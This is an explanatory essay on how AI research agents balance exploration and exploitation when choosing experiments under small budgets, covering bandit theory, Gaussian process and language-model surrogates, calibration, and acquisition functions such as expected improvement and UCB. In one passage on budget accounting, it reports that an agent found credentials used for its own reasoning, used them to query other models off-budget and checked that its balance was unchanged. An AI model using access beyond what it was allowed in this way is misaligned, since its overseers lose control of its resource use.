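# Exploration and exploitation when an AI agent chooses its next experiment under a limited trial budget

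## Choosing the next experiment when trials are few

The exploration–exploitation trade-off is the conflict between acting on what one already knows and gathering knowledge that would improve later actions. Statisticians have studied it since the 1930s, at first for medical treatments. It matters most when trials are few and expensive, as they ordinarily are for an AI research agent. Such an agent is built on a language model; it proposes experiments, runs them and uses the results to decide what to run next, and it can usually think of more experiments than its budget allows.

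Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RSIGym*, gave the language model Claude Opus 5 a budget of $500 to raise a smaller model's score on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. In one run, which cost $468.99, the agent had no internet access and could change only the smaller model's training data. It trained nine versions. Five of the versions it tested scored between 3.4% and 5.6%, and increasing the data from 45 examples to 1,691 made no difference. The agent later traced the failure to its data format, which mixed the model's reasoning into its answers and so taught it not to reason. It corrected the format and submitted a version that scored 10.1% in its own test. That version's official score was 7.9%, below the 10.5% the model scored before any of this training.

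In hindsight, testing a different format early would have taught the agent more than testing another, larger data set in the old one. But the agent had to choose before it saw the results, and each choice left less money for the next.

Some agents can run many more experiments than this. The essay *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that tried about 700 changes to a language model's training code in two days, at minutes per test, and kept about 20 of them. The order of the tests hardly matters when they are that quick, but choosing the order is the main difficulty when the agent has only nine trials.

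### The problem stated formally

Call an experiment that the agent could run next a candidate, and call one experiment that it runs and pays for a trial. The agent has a set $X$ of candidates. Each candidate $x$ has a true score $f(x)$, which the agent does not know, but it starts with a prior belief: a probability distribution over what the scores might be. A trial of $x$ costs $c(x)$ and returns a result

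$$y = f(x) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The agent can go on until the costs add up to its budget $B$. Then it recommends one candidate, $\hat{x}$. What it needs is a policy, meaning a rule that picks each trial in the light of all results so far, that makes the expected value of $f(\hat{x})$ as large as possible within the budget.

Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, described the same difficulty in a much smaller problem. An experimenter wants to estimate the difference between the averages of two populations from a fixed number of observations. The best way to divide the observations depends on how much each population varies, which the experimenter doesn't know. A pilot sample would help, but a small one gives a poor estimate of the variation, and a large one leaves too few observations to make use of the estimate. Robbins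 thought this dilemma was characteristic of all sequential design problems, and the nine training runs above are an example.

Some versions of the problem have additional rules. In *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026), AI agents choose which candidates to measure in campaigns built on published laboratory studies. The list of candidates is complete from the start, and the agent selects from it in a fixed number of equal batches, without measuring any candidate twice. Budgets are small relative to the lists. In a campaign on nucleases, enzymes that cut DNA, the agent can measure 384 of 20,000 designs, and no campaign allows it to measure more than 10.6% of the list.

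A standard way of tackling the problem is a loop with four steps:

1. Predict. A surrogate model, which is a cheap statistical stand-in for the real experiment, gives each candidate a predicted result and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is.
2. Score. An acquisition function turns those two numbers into a single score per candidate.
3. Run. The agent spends a trial on the candidate with the highest score.
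4. Update. The surrogate model takes in the result, which may change its predictions for candidates that nobody has tested, and the loop starts again.

A language-model agent may choose its next experiment by reading its past results, without an explicit surrogate model or acquisition function. Its choices still imply some prediction and some weighing of uncertainty, so an observer can compare them with the choices an explicit rule would make.

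An agent exploits when it tries the option that currently looks best, and explores when it tests an uncertain option because the result may improve later choices. These terms describe the reasons for running a trial more than the type of trial, and a single trial can serve both purposes.

### Ignorance and noise

A prediction can be wrong because the agent doesn't know the candidate's true score, or because individual results vary randomly around that score. Statisticians call the first epistemic uncertainty and the second aleatoric uncertainty, or noise. Running more trials reduces the epistemic uncertainty but not the noise in each result.

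Some numbers make the difference plain. Suppose the agent's belief about a candidate follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation $s_0 = 4$, and the noise in one trial has standard deviation $\sigma = 3$. After $n$ trials of that candidate the remaining standard deviation $s_n$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{s_n^2} = \frac{1}{s_0^2} + \frac{n}{\sigma^2}.$$

One trial reduces the standard deviation of the agent's uncertainty about a candidate's true score from 4 to 2.4, four trials reduce it to 1.4, and sixteen to 0.7. Individual results still vary around the true score with a standard deviation of 3, however many trials the agent runs. An acquisition function that favors any kind of variation can therefore waste trials on a candidate whose results are erratic but whose average the agent already knows well.

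The amount of noise in a comparison depends partly on how the agent sets it up. In the tests behind *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published by the AI company Prime Intellect in August 2026, agents looked for ways to train a small language model to a fixed level of error in fewer steps. Each training run has a random seed, a number that fixes its random choices, and the same recipe gives a slightly different error when the seed changes. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe on eight seeds and beat the target on average by a set margin. In 62 of about 100 agent runs, the agents measured the variation between seeds themselves. In 42, they also discovered that two training runs on the same seed differ, though by much less, which their instructions had not mentioned. An agent that knows this can compare two recipes on one shared seed and detect smaller differences for the same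 money.

Repeating a trial does not help, however, if the trial measures the wrong quantity. In another of the runs that Meng and colleagues report, the model Qwen3.8-27B tried to improve a copy of itself and compared its candidates on six tasks. The original scored 0.58 and the best retrained version 0.75. On the full set of 37 tasks, the retrained version scored 0.563 and the original 0.567. Some of the gain on the six tasks was probably luck, but repeating them would only have given a more precise estimate of performance on those six.

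### Two kinds of regret

To compare policies one needs a measure of how badly a policy did, and there are two common ones. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, define both. Let $f^*$ be the true score of the best candidate and $x_t$ the candidate that the agent runs in trial $t$. After $n$ trials,

$$\text{simple regret} = f^* - f(\hat{x}), \qquad \text{cumulative regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \bigl(f^* - f(x_t)\bigr).$$

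Simple regret is the shortfall of the final recommendation. Cumulative regret adds up the shortfalls of everything tried along the way.

Suppose the best possible score is 80 and the budget is four trials. A cautious agent uses all four trials on a candidate that scores 76 and recommends it, for a cumulative regret of 16 and a simple regret of 4. A second agent tries candidates that score 55, 76, 62 and 79 and recommends the last. Its cumulative regret is 48, three times as large, but its simple regret is 1.

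Which agent did better depends on whether a bad trial harms anyone. Bubeck and colleagues contrast a severe disease with a face cream. Every patient in a trial for the disease needs a good treatment, so each poor choice does harm and cumulative regret is the right measure. A cosmetics firm tests several formulas and then sells one, so it loses only the price of testing the ones it drops. Research agents are usually in the firm's position. A failed training run uses as much computing time as a successful one, nobody uses the failed model, and only the final submission is scored. The choice of measure affects which method to use, because a policy that guarantees a very low cumulative regret cannot also reduce simple regret at the fastest rate, as Bubeck and colleagues prove.

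In some cases, the results of the trials themselves also matter. When an agent experiments on a live service, its bad trials affect real users. Wen and Liu grade agents partly on the designs they measure. In their nuclease campaign, at least 190 of the 384 measured designs must be good. This requirement is closer to cumulative regret, and it penalises an agent that spends most of its budget on learning. But the agent must also deliver a model that ranks unseen designs well, which rewards learning.

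### A small example

An agent is improving a system that scores between 0 and 100. The incumbent, the best candidate tested so far, has a known score of 70. Three untested candidates remain, and the agent's belief about each one's score follows a normal distribution.

| Candidate | Predicted mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 70 | 0 |
| A | 71 | 1 |
| B | 69 | 4 |
| C | 66 | 8 |

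In the simplest version a trial reveals a candidate's true score exactly, and the result for one candidate carries no information about the others.

An agent that always tests its best guess runs A first, while one that always tests the option it knows least about runs C, even though it expects C to score four points below the incumbent. Neither agent starts with B. Repeating the incumbent would be pointless here because its score is already known and only the final recommendation counts. If performance were measured by cumulative regret, repeating it would at least add another 70 points to the total.

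### Where the ideas come from

The oldest line of work, on trials run in sequence, studies what are now called bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, or "arms", whose average payoffs it can learn only by trying them. The name "two-armed bandit", after the slot machine, dates from 1956, but *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) credits William Thompson with first stating the problem in 1933, for two treatments of unknown merit. Thompson hoped for a "considerable saving of individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment", as quoted in *Celebrating 70* (2012), an interview with the statistician Don Berry. He proposed giving each treatment a share of patients equal to the current probability that it is the better one. In *On the Theory of Apportionment* (1935), he tested this with ball bearings shaken in a cardboard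 box. When one treatment always failed and the other failed half the time, the worse treatment received only 5, 9, 7 and 5 of the 40 patients in four simulated trials. Robbins, apparently unaware of this work, posed the problem again in 1952 with two coins that pay a dollar for each head. A player who keeps the same coin after heads and switches after tails loses at most 17.2 cents per toss in the long run compared with knowing the better coin, whereas alternating can lose 50. Robbins also showed that the loss per toss falls to zero in the long run if the player uses whichever coin has the better average so far, but tosses each coin at certain preset times that become ever rarer.

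Thompson and Robbins both valued a trial by the payoffs it led to. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, instead treated cases where the purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". His measure, which draws on Claude Shannon's theory of information, is how much the result will reduce, on average, the uncertainty in the experimenter's prior belief. By this standard, an experiment can be excellent even if the option it tests is bound to lose. A test of the data format in the Terminal-Bench run could have been such an experiment.

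The third line of research deals with functions that are slow or expensive to evaluate. Robbins had posed the problem of finding a function's maximum from noisy measurements and noted that no sequential theory of it had been published. Harold Kushner published an early method in 1964. In the 1970s Jonas Mockus developed the idea of choosing the next point by its average predicted improvement, now called expected improvement. In 1998 Donald Jones, Matthias Schonlau and William Welch combined this with a practical surrogate model for slow engineering simulations. This approach is called Bayesian optimisation. Machine-learning engineers use it to tune the settings of training runs, so it most closely resembles what a research agent does.

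### What changes with AI research agents

All three traditions begin with a given set of candidates: two coins, a list of designs, a range of settings. A research agent mostly has to invent its own. *PrimeScientist* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) includes this in the formal problem. At each step the agent may write a new plan, carry out an existing one or stop, and both writing and carrying out plans use up the budget. Some invented candidates never become working experiments. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that could implement a large fraction of the ideas that language models proposed, but not all of them. Worse, a bug can make a good idea look bad. In the tests by Prime Intellect, the model Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful technique because of scaling errors in its own code.

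Reasoning also takes time that could be spent running experiments. The blog post *research loops* compares models that had a little over four hours to run five-minute experiments. The model that reasoned least before each run completed the most experiments on average. Whether reasoning less is worthwhile depends on how much each trial would have improved with more reasoning. The classical theory doesn't account for this tradeoff because it assumes deliberation takes no time.

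Researchers also disagree on what should count against the budget. Yu and colleagues count every token (the unit of text that a language model reads or writes) that the agent spends on planning and execution, but leave out computing hours. Meng and colleagues do roughly the opposite. They count training, testing and the use of other models, and track the agent's own reasoning separately. Long deliberation uses up the budget under the first rule and long training runs use it up under the second, so the same agent could sensibly choose different experiments under each. The second rule also left a loophole. In one run, Claude Opus 5 found the credentials for its own reasoning, used them to send requests to other models, and checked that its balance had not changed. The researchers stopped the run and excluded it from their results.

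## How an agent predicts the result of an untested experiment

The small example gave a predicted mean and standard deviation for every untested candidate. An agent gets these values from the surrogate model, and any error in them directly affects which trial it chooses.

The Gaussian process was the standard surrogate for decades, and it is still the easiest to work through by hand. Neural networks now do better on some scientific problems, and research agents often ask a language model to predict the result.

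### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process models the true scores of all candidates, tested and untested, with a single joint normal distribution in which similar candidates tend to have similar scores. The tutorial *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes the Gaussian process as the current "state of belief" about the system under study.

The agent first chooses a prior: a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$ that apply to any candidate before the first trial. It then needs a kernel, which is a rule for how closely the scores of two candidates go together. A common choice is

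$$k(x, x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{d(x,x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the candidates (for instance, the difference between two values of a training setting) and the length scale $\ell$ controls how far the influence of a result reaches. Dividing $k$ by $s^2$ gives a similarity between 0 and 1.

Suppose $m = 60$ and $s = 10$, and the agent has tested only the incumbent, which scored exactly 70. That is ten points above the prior mean. For a candidate whose similarity to the incumbent is 0.6, the prediction moves by 0.6 of that surprise:

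$$\text{mean} = 60 + 0.6 \times (70 - 60) = 66, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = 10\sqrt{1 - 0.6^2} = 8.$$

These are the figures for candidate C in the example. A similarity of 0.9 gives a prediction of 69 with an uncertainty of 4.4, close to the figures for candidate B, and a similarity of zero leaves the prior unchanged. Candidate A's prediction of 71 would need more than one earlier result, because under this kernel a single trial cannot raise a prediction above that trial's score.

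The agent runs B, and it scores 74 instead of the predicted 69. If the similarity between B and C is 0.8, the prediction for C changes too. After the first trial, the covariance of B and C (how much they still vary together) is $100 \times (0.8 - 0.9 \times 0.6) = 26$, and B's variance is 19. Each point that B scores above its prediction therefore raises the prediction for C by 26/19, or about 1.4 points. C's mean rises from 66 to 72.8 and its standard deviation falls from 8 to 5.3, even though the agent has not run C. This effect on untested experiments, which the original example left out, is the main reason to have a surrogate, because an agent that can test only a small part of a long list has to learn about the rest from those few trials.

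For any number of noisy results $y$, the same calculation in matrix form is

$$\mu(x) = m + k_x^{\top}(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}(y - m), \qquad s^2(x) = s^2 - k_x^{\top}(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_x.$$

Here $K$ holds the kernel values between tested candidates, $k_x$ holds those between $x$ and each tested candidate, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Noise weakens a result's influence on the prediction. If the incumbent's 70 had come from a trial with $\sigma = 5$, the prediction for C would have been 64.8, with a standard deviation of 8.4.

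The second formula does not contain $y$, so uncertainty about a candidate depends only on which experiments the agent has run. A result that contradicts the predictions shrinks the standard deviations just as much as one that confirms them, unless the agent also re-estimates $s$ and $\ell$. It usually re-estimates them by choosing the values that make its past results most probable, but after a handful of trials many values fit about equally well.

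### Neural networks that report uncertainty

Distance is easy to define between experiments that differ in a few numerical settings, but harder to define between two proteins. The computing time for an exact Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of results. An alternative is to use a large pretrained network to convert each candidate into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and train a smaller network to predict the score from it. An ordinary network gives only a prediction, so the agent needs a separate way to estimate uncertainty.

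An ensemble is a set of networks that start from different random values and train on the same results. Suppose five of them predict 62, 71, 66, 58 and 73 for one candidate. The mean, 66, is the ensemble's prediction, and the standard deviation, 6.2, is an estimate of its uncertainty. The predictions are similar near tested candidates because all the networks have fitted the same results, but they can differ more further away. Networks of the same design can also make the same error, in which case the standard deviation understates the uncertainty.

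A Bayesian last layer needs only one network. The earlier layers turn a candidate into a list of features $\phi(x)$, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of them. The method keeps a normal distribution over the weights, with mean $\bar{w}$ and covariance $S$. The prediction has mean $\bar{w}^{\top}\phi(x)$ and variance $\phi(x)^{\top} S\, \phi(x)$. This amounts to a Gaussian process whose kernel comes from the network. It takes little computation because the size of $S$ depends on the number of features, not the number of trials. However, the variance covers only uncertainty about these weights and does not account for anything important that the features miss.

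*Practical Bayesian Optimization for Scientific Discovery* (Chaudhry, Murphy and colleagues, 2026), a paper submitted to a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, compared surrogates on 61 tasks involving proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules. Neural surrogates consistently beat Gaussian processes when paired with Thompson sampling, and ensembles and Bayesian last layers did particularly well. In Thompson sampling, which developed from a 1933 proposal by Thompson, the agent draws one plausible set of scores from the surrogate and runs the candidate that scores highest in that set. With an ensemble, the agent can pick one of the networks at random and use its predictions as the scores. Because the tasks involved sequences and molecules, the finding gives an agent that is tuning three numerical settings little reason to abandon its Gaussian process.

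Chaudhry and colleagues also varied the batch size while keeping the total number of trials fixed. Smaller batches reached peak performance sooner and found more of the best candidates, whichever surrogate they used. An agent that runs 100 trials in one batch must choose them all from its initial predictions, but with ten batches of ten it can update those predictions nine times before choosing the last batch. Smaller batches take longer, since a laboratory can often process a whole plate of samples as quickly as a single one.

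### Language models as surrogates

In AI research, a candidate experiment is often a paragraph describing an idea, or a change to code. There is no obvious way to measure how similar two candidates are, and at the start the agent has no results to fit a model to. A language model can at least process text and code, and its training data covers many similar experiments.

An early example is LLAMBO, which Tennison Liu and colleagues published in 2024 for tuning the settings of machine-learning models. They gave GPT-3.5 the past settings and their scores as text and asked it to predict the score of a new setting. According to *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the method produced numerical predictions with uncertainty estimates. The language model also suggested the first settings to try and generated later candidates (*Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian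 Optimization*, 2026).

Current models forecast results with moderate accuracy. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models write 288 changes to working solutions for eight small machine-learning competitions, half meant to raise the score and half to lower it. They ran each change once and kept 269 results. Five models then predicted the new scores from the task, the current code and the change. Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its $R^2$, the share of variance that forecasts and outcomes have in common, was 0.49. Kimi K3 did worst, with 69% and 0.13. If forecasts and outcomes are jointly normal, an agent that runs the top-ranked of many ideas gets on average $\sqrt{R^2}$ of the best idea's gain, which is about 70% with Opus 5.5 and 36% with Kimi K3. Accuracy also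 varied greatly by task. GPT-6 Astra's $R^2$ was 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another.

All five models underestimated large changes. When a change had moved the score by two standard deviations of the task's outcomes, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted 1.2, a ratio of about 0.61. An agent choosing an experiment has only the forecast, so it needs the average gain per unit of forecast gain, which is $R^2$ divided by the model's ratio. When Opus 5.5 forecasts a gain of one standard deviation, the average gain is about 0.8 standard deviations, and for Kimi K3 it is about 0.6. An agent should therefore shrink these forecasts somewhat, even though they are too small for the changes that turn out to be large.

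An agent can ask for a rating of an untested experiment instead of a forecast in the experiment's units. The research system DeepScientist, for example, uses ratings from 0 to 100. Ratings are easy to collect, but a rating of 80 has no fixed relation to the best score so far or to the resources a trial would use.

A third option is to compare candidates in pairs. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach because language models had forecast absolute results unreliably in early experiments. It builds on AIRA-dojo, an agent that improves machine-learning programs by repeatedly modifying the best one so far. Normally the agent writes one modification and runs it. In the paper's version, it writes 15, and a language model compares them in a knockout tournament, with the plans, the code and the scores of earlier solutions in its prompt. Only the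 winner gets a full run. In a second variant, the model also runs small pilot experiments under a five-minute limit before choosing.

Foster and colleagues tested this on 20 tasks, with ten 24-hour runs per task, each on one GPU. On a scale where 1 matches the best published result, the unguided agent, which chose at random among its candidates, averaged 0.684. The average rose to 0.711 with the tournament and 0.729 with pilots. Running all the candidates at each step and keeping the one with the best validation score, without counting the rejected candidates against the budget, scored 0.748. Pilots therefore closed about 70% of the gap between the unguided agent and this score. With either the tournament or pilots, the agent reached the unguided agent's final score in about 15 hours. Individual runs vary a lot, though. On a random task, a guided run beats an unguided one only about 59% of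 the time, and the lower end of the confidence interval is just above 50%.

A separate test measured the judgements directly on 1,000 pairs of past candidates. The right answer was the candidate that led to the higher score later in the search, so an idea that needed further work could still be the right choice. Three leading models were right 65% to 67% of the time from reading alone. GPT-5 was right 79% of the time with five minutes of pilot experiments and 84% with four hours. Most of the benefit came in the first five minutes, so a short, rough trial can be worth running before a longer one.

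A tournament produces a winner but no standard deviation, so an agent that relies on it can't apply a rule that rewards uncertainty.

### Whether language models use the results

A Gaussian process changes its predictions when a surprising result comes in, but a language model might make the same choices whatever results its prompt contains. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) tested this with an agent that searched for genes whose suppression has a chosen effect on a cell, in five rounds of 128 genes. One version of the agent received the true results after each round, and another received results shuffled among the genes. Averaged over five data sets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 53 relevant genes with the true results and 54 with the shuffled ones. Two smaller open models also did slightly better with shuffled results.

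Gupta and colleagues found that a Gaussian process beat the two open models in 5 of 10 comparisons, and a simpler linear method beat them in 8. These results are more mixed than their conclusion that classical methods consistently outperform such agents.

A newer model, by contrast, did benefit from feedback. *Towards AI Scientists that learn from the lab* (2026), the drug-discovery company Owkin's report on its own study, tested agents on stored measurements of about 8,000 gene knockouts, with ten rounds of 100 genes each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found an average of 20.4 hits without feedback and 29.3 with it. A more elaborate agent, which also received data on how the cells had changed, found 31.4 with true results and about 18 with scrambled ones. Scrambled results can do harm only if they influence the agent's choices, so the drop is good evidence that the agent was using the content of the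 results. The previous version, Sonnet 4.5, gained only 1.7 hits from feedback, a difference that could be chance. Nearly half the genes it proposed were not in the library and were replaced with random picks.

The Gaussian process in Owkin's test found 19.5 hits, fewer than the language model found without feedback. But it measured similarity by which proteins interact, which may poorly predict how a knockout changes a cell's appearance.

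The gain from feedback isn't always that large. *Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) omitted the results in its control condition, which avoids misleading the model. Across 20 gene screens, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4.7 times as many hits as random choice when it saw the results and 4.4 times as many when it didn't. Most of its success therefore came from knowledge it had before the first trial. The researchers also trained a small network on 1,349 past screens, specifically to exploit incoming results, and it found 4.8 times as many hits as random choice. When Gemini chose the experiments for the first three rounds and the network chose them for the remaining seven, they found 5.7 times as many.

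Records of past experiments help more in the AI research that Wang and colleagues studied. They collected 2,653 experiments on training and running AI models, which used about 172,000 GPU-hours, and had Claude Opus 5 predict the gains from changes it had not seen. Adding records from the same research setting raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual gains (1 means a perfect ordering) from 0.51 to 0.77. In one setting, the worst of 13 models with records predicted better than the best model without them. These records each covered 34 to 536 experiments, and an agent with a budget of nine trials will not build up such a history itself. It may be able to use records from other settings instead, which raised the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73.

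A method that matches experiments by surface similarity can make wrong predictions when it relies on records from other settings. In one case, a nearest-neighbour method predicted that a variant of the Muon training algorithm would help because similar changes had helped elsewhere. But this setting already used Muon, and the variant made the results worse. Opus 5, which had no records to draw on, had predicted the size of the decline almost exactly.

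Language models have less advantage when the candidates are molecules or sequences. On their 61 tasks, Chaudhry and colleagues found that a conventional surrogate using embeddings beat a language model given past results in its prompt. A language model can also assist a conventional surrogate, but repeated feedback from the language model may add little. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, Zeng and Luo (2026) let Claude Opus 5 revise both a predictor of protein fitness and the rule for choosing measurements, over six batches of 96. They detected no gain over taking the model's advice once, at the start, though their data do not rule out a small gain.

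### Calibration

A surrogate is calibrated if its stated uncertainty matches the size of its errors. If its predictions are normal distributions whose standard deviations include the noise in the trial, about 68% of results should fall within one standard deviation of the prediction and about 95% within two.

An overconfident surrogate can make the agent pass over a candidate like C. With a mean of 66 and a standard deviation of 8, C has a 31% chance of beating the incumbent's 70 and a 7% chance of reaching 78. If the surrogate gave the standard deviation as 2, those chances would drop to 2% and about one in a billion. Candidate B, with a mean of 69 and a standard deviation of 4, would then have both the higher prediction and the greater uncertainty, so any acquisition function that rewards high predictions, uncertainty or a mixture of the two would rank B above C.

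If the surrogate is overconfident about every candidate, the agent may stop exploring. In the Gaussian process above, setting $s$ to 2.5 instead of 10 would leave the means for B and C unchanged but make their standard deviations a quarter of the size. If every standard deviation in the table shrinks by that much, adding two standard deviations to each prediction gives 71.5 for A, 71 for B and 70 for C. The agent then runs A, as it would if it ignored uncertainty. With the original standard deviations, the totals are 73, 77 and 82, so the agent runs C.

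Overconfidence is also hard to correct, because when a surrogate understates its uncertainty, the agent avoids the trials that would reveal the error. Overstated uncertainty is easier to correct because it leads the agent to run doubtful candidates, and their results reduce the error.

Still, the results the agent already has may show that its standard deviations are too small. With $s = 2.5$, the incumbent's 70 was four standard deviations above the prior mean, which should happen about once in 30,000 cases. The agent can also write down each prediction before the trial and count how many results fall within one standard deviation. Out of nine results, about six should do so if the surrogate is calibrated, and about two if its standard deviations are four times too small. Nine trials are enough to detect an error that large, and the agent can then widen its standard deviations to match,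 but they are too few to detect an error of 20%, which changes the expected count only from six to five.

The agent's own choice of trials can distort such checks. Zeng and Luo used cross-validation, which hides some of the measured results and predicts them from the rest. Cross-validation understated the predictor's accuracy, compared with a separate test set, by 0.03 on their correlation scale when the measured proteins were chosen at random, and by 0.18 when a rule chose them for variety. Calibration may also worsen as a project goes on. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) describes a "confidence cliff" in automated research, where the agent's judgement of what to try next becomes firmer and less reliable as successes accumulate.

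If a language model gives only point forecasts, the agent can estimate their uncertainty from past errors. An $R^2$ of 0.49 means that outcomes scatter around the corrected forecast with about 0.7 of the task's standard deviation. But that number is the same for every idea, so it gives the agent no reason to explore one idea over another. *GPU Forecasters* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires a calibrated uncertainty with each forecast when language models predict how fast a program will run on a graphics chip. The search for faster programs uses this uncertainty to decide which forecasts are reliable enough to act on. On most tasks, it found faster programs than a search without forecasts that used the same GPU time.

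## Scores that look one trial ahead

Four commonly used acquisition functions are probability of improvement, expected improvement (EI), the upper confidence bound (UCB) and Thompson sampling. All four score only the next trial, so they take little computation. According to *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, such rules usually work well enough, and planning further ahead helps mainly when the agent can run very few trials.

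A small example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose the incumbent has a known score of 70, and the agent predicts scores of 71 for candidate A, 69 for B and 66 for C, with standard deviations of 1, 4 and 8 respectively.

### Probability of improvement

Kushner's 1964 method scores each candidate by its chance of beating the incumbent. Let $\mu$ and $s$ be the candidate's predicted mean and standard deviation, and $f^+$ the incumbent's score. Then

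$$z = \frac{\mu - f^+}{s}, \qquad \mathrm{PI} = \Phi(z),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For A, B and C the values of $z$ are 1, −0.25 and −0.5, which give probabilities of 0.84, 0.40 and 0.31. The agent runs A.

This rule ignores the size of the gain. Suppose a fourth candidate has a predicted score of 70.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Its chance of beating the incumbent is 98%, so the agent would run it before A, although it is unlikely to gain more than 0.2 points.

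Probability of improvement also penalizes uncertainty in any candidate whose predicted mean is already above the incumbent. If A's standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, its probability of improvement would fall from 0.84 to 0.69, even though a large gain would be more likely. In practice this makes the agent exploit too much, as De Ath, Everson and colleagues (2019) explain in *Greed is Good*. The usual remedy is to score candidates by their chance of beating a target set above the incumbent. In the example, a target below 71.67 selects A, one between 71.67 and 72 selects B, and a higher one selects C. There is no natural way to choose the target, and here raising it by about a third of a point can change the choice from A to C.

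### Expected improvement

EI takes the size of the gain into account. It is the average amount by which the candidate would beat the incumbent, counting shortfalls as zero:

$$\mathrm{EI} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(f(x) - f^+,\, 0)\bigr].$$

For a normal prediction, write the true score as $\mu + s u$, where $u$ is a standard normal variable with density $\varphi(u)$. The candidate beats the incumbent only when $u > -z$, so

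$$\mathrm{EI} = \int_{-z}^{\infty} (\mu - f^+ + s u)\,\varphi(u)\,du = (\mu - f^+)\,\Phi(z) + s\,\varphi(z).$$

The first term is the constant $\mu - f^+$ times the chance that $u$ exceeds $-z$, which by symmetry is $\Phi(z)$. The second term follows because the derivative of $\varphi(u)$ is $-u\varphi(u)$, so the integral of $u\varphi(u)$ from $-z$ to $\infty$ is $\varphi(z)$.

| Candidate | First term | Second term | EI |
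|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 0.24 | 1.08 |
| B | −0.40 | 1.55 | 1.15 |
| C | −1.23 | 2.82 | 1.58 |

The first term rewards a high prediction. It is negative for B and C because the surrogate predicts that both will score below the incumbent. The second term rewards uncertainty, most of all when the prediction is close to the incumbent's score. The agent runs C, which has only a 31% chance of beating the incumbent, but its average gain if it does is 5.1 points, compared with 1.3 for A.

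Some researchers have put different weights on the two terms to control how much the agent explores. De Ath and colleagues show that with all the weight on the first term, the agent prefers the less uncertain of two candidates with the same predicted mean. The unweighted sum doesn't have this problem, because an extra point of predicted mean raises EI by $\Phi(z)$ and an extra point of standard deviation raises it by $\varphi(z)$, and both are always positive. For C these values are 0.31 and 0.35, so an extra point of standard deviation raises EI slightly more than an extra point of predicted mean. For A they are 0.84 and 0.24.

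Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, derives EI as the best policy for an agent that will stop after the next trial and must recommend an option it has already tested. With one trial left, running C gives an expected final score of 71.6, while running either A or B gives 71.1.

With more trials left, the rule misses part of a trial's value. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018) points out that EI assumes the main benefit of a trial is an improvement at the candidate tested. When the candidates were related, a good result for B raised the prediction for C from 66 to 72.8, but B's EI score leaves out that effect. The next section covers the knowledge gradient, which includes it.

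### Upper confidence bound

UCB adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the prediction:

$$\mathrm{UCB} = \mu + \kappa s.$$

$\kappa$ (kappa) sets how much the agent explores. In the example, the scores are $71 + \kappa$, $69 + 4\kappa$ and $66 + 8\kappa$. The agent runs A if $\kappa$ is below 0.67, B if it is between 0.67 and 0.75, and C if it is above 0.75. The agent is ranking the candidates by a percentile of their predictions, and $\kappa$ sets which percentile. It chooses A at percentiles up to the 75th and C at percentiles above the 77th.

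De Ath and colleagues prove that neither EI nor UCB ever selects a candidate if another has both a higher predicted mean and a higher standard deviation. This rules out none of A, B and C, because among them a higher mean always comes with a lower standard deviation.

### Where kappa comes from

The best-known theory of $\kappa$ comes from Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*. They assume that the true scores are a draw from a Gaussian process whose kernel the agent knows, with a prior variance of at most 1, and that the noise is normal with a known standard deviation $\sigma$. For a list of $N$ candidates, the agent uses in trial $t$

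$$\kappa_t = \sqrt{2 \ln\left(\frac{N t^2 \pi^2}{6\delta}\right)},$$

where $\delta$ is the chance of failure that it accepts. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, its cumulative regret $R_n$ then satisfies, for every number of trials $n$,

$$R_n \le \kappa_n \sqrt{C\, n\, \gamma_n}, \qquad C = \frac{8}{\ln(1 + \sigma^{-2})}.$$

Here $\gamma_n$ is the most information that any $n$ trials could give about the scores. It grows slowly for common kernels, so the average regret per trial falls towards zero.

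The proof starts with a $\kappa_t$ large enough that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every true score stays within $\kappa_t$ standard deviations of its prediction in every trial. The probability that a given candidate's score falls outside this range in a given trial is at most $e^{-\kappa_t^2/2}$, and with the formula for $\kappa_t$, these probabilities sum to at most $\delta$ over all candidates and all future trials.

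If the limits hold, the best candidate's UCB is at least its true score, and the candidate the agent runs has a UCB at least as high. The true score of the candidate it runs is at most $2\kappa_t s$ below its UCB, so the trial's regret is at most $2\kappa_t s$. The regret can therefore be large only if the agent was very uncertain about the candidate. But such a trial also provides a lot of information, and $\gamma_n$ limits the total information the agent can gain.

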